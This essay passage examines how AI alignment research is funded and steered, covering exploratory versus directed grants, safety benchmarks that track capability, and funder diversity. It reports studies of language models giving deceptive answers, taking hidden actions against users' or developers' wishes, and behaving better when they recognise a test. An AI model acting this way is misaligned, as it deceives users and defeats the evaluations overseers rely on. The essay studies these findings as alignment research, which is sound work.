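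### Two attempts to widen the search

AE Studio, then a company of about 150 programmers, designers and engineers, used its consulting profits to pay for research on connecting brains to computers. In December 2023 it described its "neglected approaches", listing ten ideas that included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and lobbying governments to fund alignment. It expected most such ideas to fail but wanted "many shots on goal". Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff work this way.

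One of the ideas, which AE Studio calls self-other overlap training, has produced results. Developers adjust a model so that its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and about others. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which a burglar asks a model which room holds the valuable object. A small model, Mistral 7B, gave a deceptive answer 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. In two larger models, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%. The scenario is very simple, and lying to a burglar is arguably right, so the experiment shows that the training changes behaviour but not that it would make a powerful system trustworthy. It also shows that an idea from outside the main agendas can be developed far enough for others to test.

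In 2022, Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month paid programme meant to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were following their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established work. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. Together they had written about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

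The organiser, Adam Shimi, blames the recruitment first. Conjecture had advertised on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers where people already interested in AI safety meet, so people such as linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. He also thinks he should have selected more strongly for independence and started teaching participants to find flaws in existing ideas sooner. By the end he doubted the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves the question of how to solve alignment to somebody else.

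Five people are far too few for a verdict. If each had a one-in-five chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 33% of the time. Shimi also judged them only a few weeks after the programme ended, and the value of such work might take years to appear. The recruitment problem is more informative because it resembles what happened in the rebuilt Picbreeder. Asking for variety didn't produce much of it when the people came from similar places.

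MATS, now one of the field's main training programmes, had no such target and did better. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it began as a side project by some students around Stanford, who thought there should be a summer programme for future alignment researchers. Its first grant, in 2019, was $250,000. The letter says that many of the foundation's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". A funder naturally remembers the small grants that grew, so the letter doesn't show how often small grants grow.

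### If there are only a few years

Many people in alignment think that AI could transform society within a few years. The DeepMind team gives this as one of its reasons for preferring work on tasks, and Shimi says that training a new generation makes more sense when there is more time to solve the problem. In the TRACES histories, 70% of the research done without a practical aim came at least 20 years before the innovation. If alignment has five years, most research of that kind will come too late to help.

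But nobody knows the date, and a funder has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose a directed project is worth 1 whether time turns out to be short or long, while an exploratory one is worth 3 if time is long and nothing if it is short. If q is the chance that time is long, the exploratory project is the better choice when

3q > 1

so q has to be above one third. A funder who thinks a short period is more likely than not, at 60%, should still choose exploration. The answer changes if directed work matters more when time is short, perhaps because the world will be less prepared. If it is then worth 2, the condition becomes

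3q > 2(1 − q) + q

and q has to be above a half.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar hedge. One team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the foundation's other AI teams consider a range of arrival dates. Exploration can also produce useful results sooner when findings spread quickly, as in the ten-team example, and alignment researchers share a lot online. AI agents may speed this up further, though so far they have mostly combined known ideas.

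### Safety scores that mislead

The program in the maze experiments could always detect when a robot had reached the exit. Alignment researchers have no such check for the systems they worry about most, so they have to use proxies. Those systems don't exist yet, and a dangerous one might behave well until it had a reason not to.

Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) examined the field's own scoreboards in *Safetywashing*. They took dozens of language models and combined their results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills into one number for each model, its capability score. They then calculated

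capability correlation = rank correlation between models' capability scores and their safety scores

A value of 1 means that the safety test ranks the models exactly as the capability score does, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Many safety tests had high values, including tests of moral knowledge and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others did not, including some tests of bias and of resistance to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models did worse on a test that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as unsafe, because they had more of it.

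A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that knows more is less likely to mislead people by mistake. But the test is still a poor guide for choosing alignment research, since a company can raise the score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also compared different models, so their results can't show whether a particular technique improves safety at a fixed level of capability. They recommend that people who design safety tests report the correlation with capability and look for measures that capability alone won't improve.

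Sonnet 4.5 achieved its perfect result partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and a low correlation with capabilities would not rule this out. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take hidden actions against its users' or developers' wishes, and the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced bad behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

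This is close to deception as Stanley and Lehman define it. Researchers who keep whichever training method gives the lowest rate of bad behaviour could end up selecting for models that recognise tests. The DeepMind team recognises the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their intention to lie, which would score perfectly on a careless test. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to replace it when it does. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice the divergence first, as Anthropic did when the rate fell suspiciously to zero.

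Researchers exploring freely would also need a reliable way to tell whether they had found a method that would keep a superhuman system safe. The lack of such a test weakens the case for using scores to direct research, but it doesn't make exploration any better at solving alignment.

Theory may be a more reliable guide for alignment research than metrics. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do rigorous alignment research, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that theorists have more sources of "ground truth" than researchers who optimize metrics. For example, a computer can check a proof. But a correct theorem can rest on assumptions that real AI systems don't meet, which was Stanley and Lehman's complaint about the demand for proofs in AI generally.

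### Stepping stones that make AI more dangerous

An alignment project can produce a result that helps companies build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, whereas a robot that stops in a useless corner of a maze does no harm. Stepping stones are valuable because they go into an archive that everybody can use, so publishing a dangerous result makes it available to everybody as well.

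The best-known case came from directed safety work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down. They showed that a program could learn a goal from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. With about 900 such choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify with a formula. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. The method made models better behaved and much more commercially useful, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

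Interpretability has had smaller effects of this kind. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that the field has contributed little to AI's progress. One of its examples is the discovery of induction heads, mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. This discovery helped researchers design better versions of another kind of model, which the essay counts as a success, as would anyone who wants better models. Researchers first found induction heads in very small networks. The DeepMind team now holds work on such networks to a higher standard because the results may not carry over. That standard might have screened out the discovery of induction heads, which was a real stepping stone to more capable models.

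One person who replied to the DeepMind post agrees that open-ended curiosity drives important discoveries, but asks whether it is "also what got humanity into its current mess", since it drove much of AI's progress. They would hesitate to encourage more of it, even among safety researchers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle for such cases in 2002, usually called differential technological development. People should try to slow technologies that increase catastrophic risk and speed up those that reduce it. Applied to a single project, this means comparing two products. If the project has a chance s of a safety advance worth S, and a chance c of a capability advance that does harm H, it is worth doing when

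s · S > c · H

A project chosen because it is interesting may do well on both sides of this comparison, and funders can't tell which side is larger from how interesting it is. Applying the principle also requires the kind of forecast about distant consequences that Stanley and Lehman think people can't make. The principle may be practical for judging the next step, though. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research and suggests testing whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while barely improving its ability to attack them. Researchers can measure both skills before and after the training, so they don't need to predict where the work will lead in twenty years.

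AE Studio has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it warned that several of its ideas could also help bad actors. It now looks for alignment methods that also make a model more capable, reasoning that developers will keep such methods as they improve their systems and may remove any that reduce performance. This could get safety techniques into wide use. But every success also speeds up AI development, so the approach makes sense only if the alignment gained is worth more than the time lost.

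In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Adrian Currie makes a case for creativity that avoids some of this danger. He argues that risks from new technologies are too complex and unfamiliar for ordinary scientific habits, and that science as currently organised rewards caution. He wants a "well-adapted" science, with incentives fitted to the problem. His argument concerns the study of risks, where an odd idea is mostly harmless, so it supports freely exploring how AI might go wrong more strongly than freely exploring how to build it. A funder could follow that distinction by letting theorists and historians choose their own questions while reviewing experiments on powerful models for danger.

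### Who works on alignment and who pays

The most recent broad survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts about 800 links into research agendas and estimates how many people work on many of them. Its compilers call it shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry. In the parts with estimates, by far the largest group is "iterative alignment", which adjusts models by training them on better outputs and has the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. Work on making models forget dangerous knowledge has between 10 and 50. AE Studio has roughly 15 people, far fewer than iterative alignment.

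The AI industry pays for iterative alignment because it makes products work, and would probably do so even if no safety foundation existed, so philanthropic taste can't explain most of that imbalance. Even so, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies the review compares. The review leaves out work that is hard to find, such as private documents, and mostly covers problems that people can already write papers about. It will therefore miss many early stepping stones if they are hard to describe.

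Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder with published figures. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million) from more than a dozen backers. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a call from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, offers grants that can reach $5 million or more. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's survey of the field.

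Funding for alignment research has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Shallow Review, the survey's website, puts the field's growth at about 20% a year, which would make it 44% larger after two years. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments rose about sixfold in the same period. Some of that money will be spent over several years, but the difference still suggests that a shortage of people and ideas now limits the field more than a shortage of funds, and that it is easier to pay someone to explore than to persuade someone to start.

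A few decisions now shape a large part of the field. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the grant to July 2026. A plan for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety won $10 million after 12 days. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation's technical team also pitches neglected topics to possible grantees, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

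This removes the need for a panel to agree, which is the obstacle Stanley and Lehman complain about most. In that respect Coefficient Giving resembles DARPA more than NIH. But its staff work together and choose for one institution, so their judgements may err in the same direction. A foundation with a dozen thoughtful grantmakers is more varied than the single model that filled the rebuilt Picbreeder with can lids, but much less varied than a dozen separate foundations.

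### Three ways to divide the money

A field could spend everything on directed work, reserve a share for exploration, or divide its money among several funders with different tastes. Which is best depends on how likely a funder is to back the right approach and how much a small start achieves. To compare them, suppose that only one approach to alignment would work, and that if it receives a share x of the field's money, its chance of success is

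1 − e^(−3x)

That is 95% with all the money and 53% with a quarter of it. Suppose also that a funder favours the right approach with probability r. A fully directed funder spends everything on its favourite. A funder with a reserve spends 80% on its favourite and splits the rest equally among five other approaches, which include the right one if its favourite is wrong. Four separate funders each spend a quarter of the money on their own favourite. The table gives the overall chance of success under these invented numbers.

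| Assumptions | All directed | One-fifth reserved | Four funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| r is 0.5, tastes are independent | 48% | 51% | 71% |
| r is 0.9, tastes are independent | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| r is 0.5, all four funders share one taste | 48% | 51% | 48% |
| r is 0.5, less time (the 3 in the formula becomes 1) | 32% | 29% | 37% |
| r is 0.9, nothing works with under 90% of the money | 86% | 0% | 62% |

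Directed spending wins outright only in the last row, where the right approach is fairly clear and needs nearly all the field's resources. A crash programme to build one very expensive safety system might fit that description, but most alignment research doesn't, since many of its agendas began with a few people and modest computing budgets.

The reserve is worth having in the first row because the funder is wrong half the time. With these numbers, it remains worthwhile as long as r is below about 0.73. With twenty neglected approaches instead of five, each would get so little that r would have to be below 0.42. A reserve therefore does more good when somebody can narrow the list of neglected ideas, even roughly. It loses its advantage when time is short, because small sums achieve less. According to AE Studio, under 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the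 time AGI arrives. That suggests a low r, although a method can be inadequate now and still be the right one to develop.

Several funders do best in three of the five rows, but only if they really differ. In the third row, four foundations with the same taste do no better than one. The same is true of funders that pool their money. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI is giving the Alignment Project £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it. All this money goes through a single selection process, so for this purpose the coalition counts as one funder.

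Having more funders also makes it likelier that somebody pays for a dangerous project. If each of four funders has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a hazardous project to be safe, the chance that at least one will fund it is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Funders could reduce it by agreeing to respect one another's warnings that a project is dangerous, while still disagreeing about which projects are promising. Consensus would then decide only what nobody should fund. Alignment research, unlike the maze, gives funders a good reason to keep consensus for that one purpose.

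Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public may soon give the field much more money. Many of these donors will have worked at the same few companies and know the same researchers. If they ask Coefficient Giving which projects to support, the field will have more money but about the same variety of tastes among the people choosing projects. Donors could add variety by hiring grantmakers from other disciplines, or by giving individual researchers budgets to grant to others, as Resolution plans to do with a small part of its grant.
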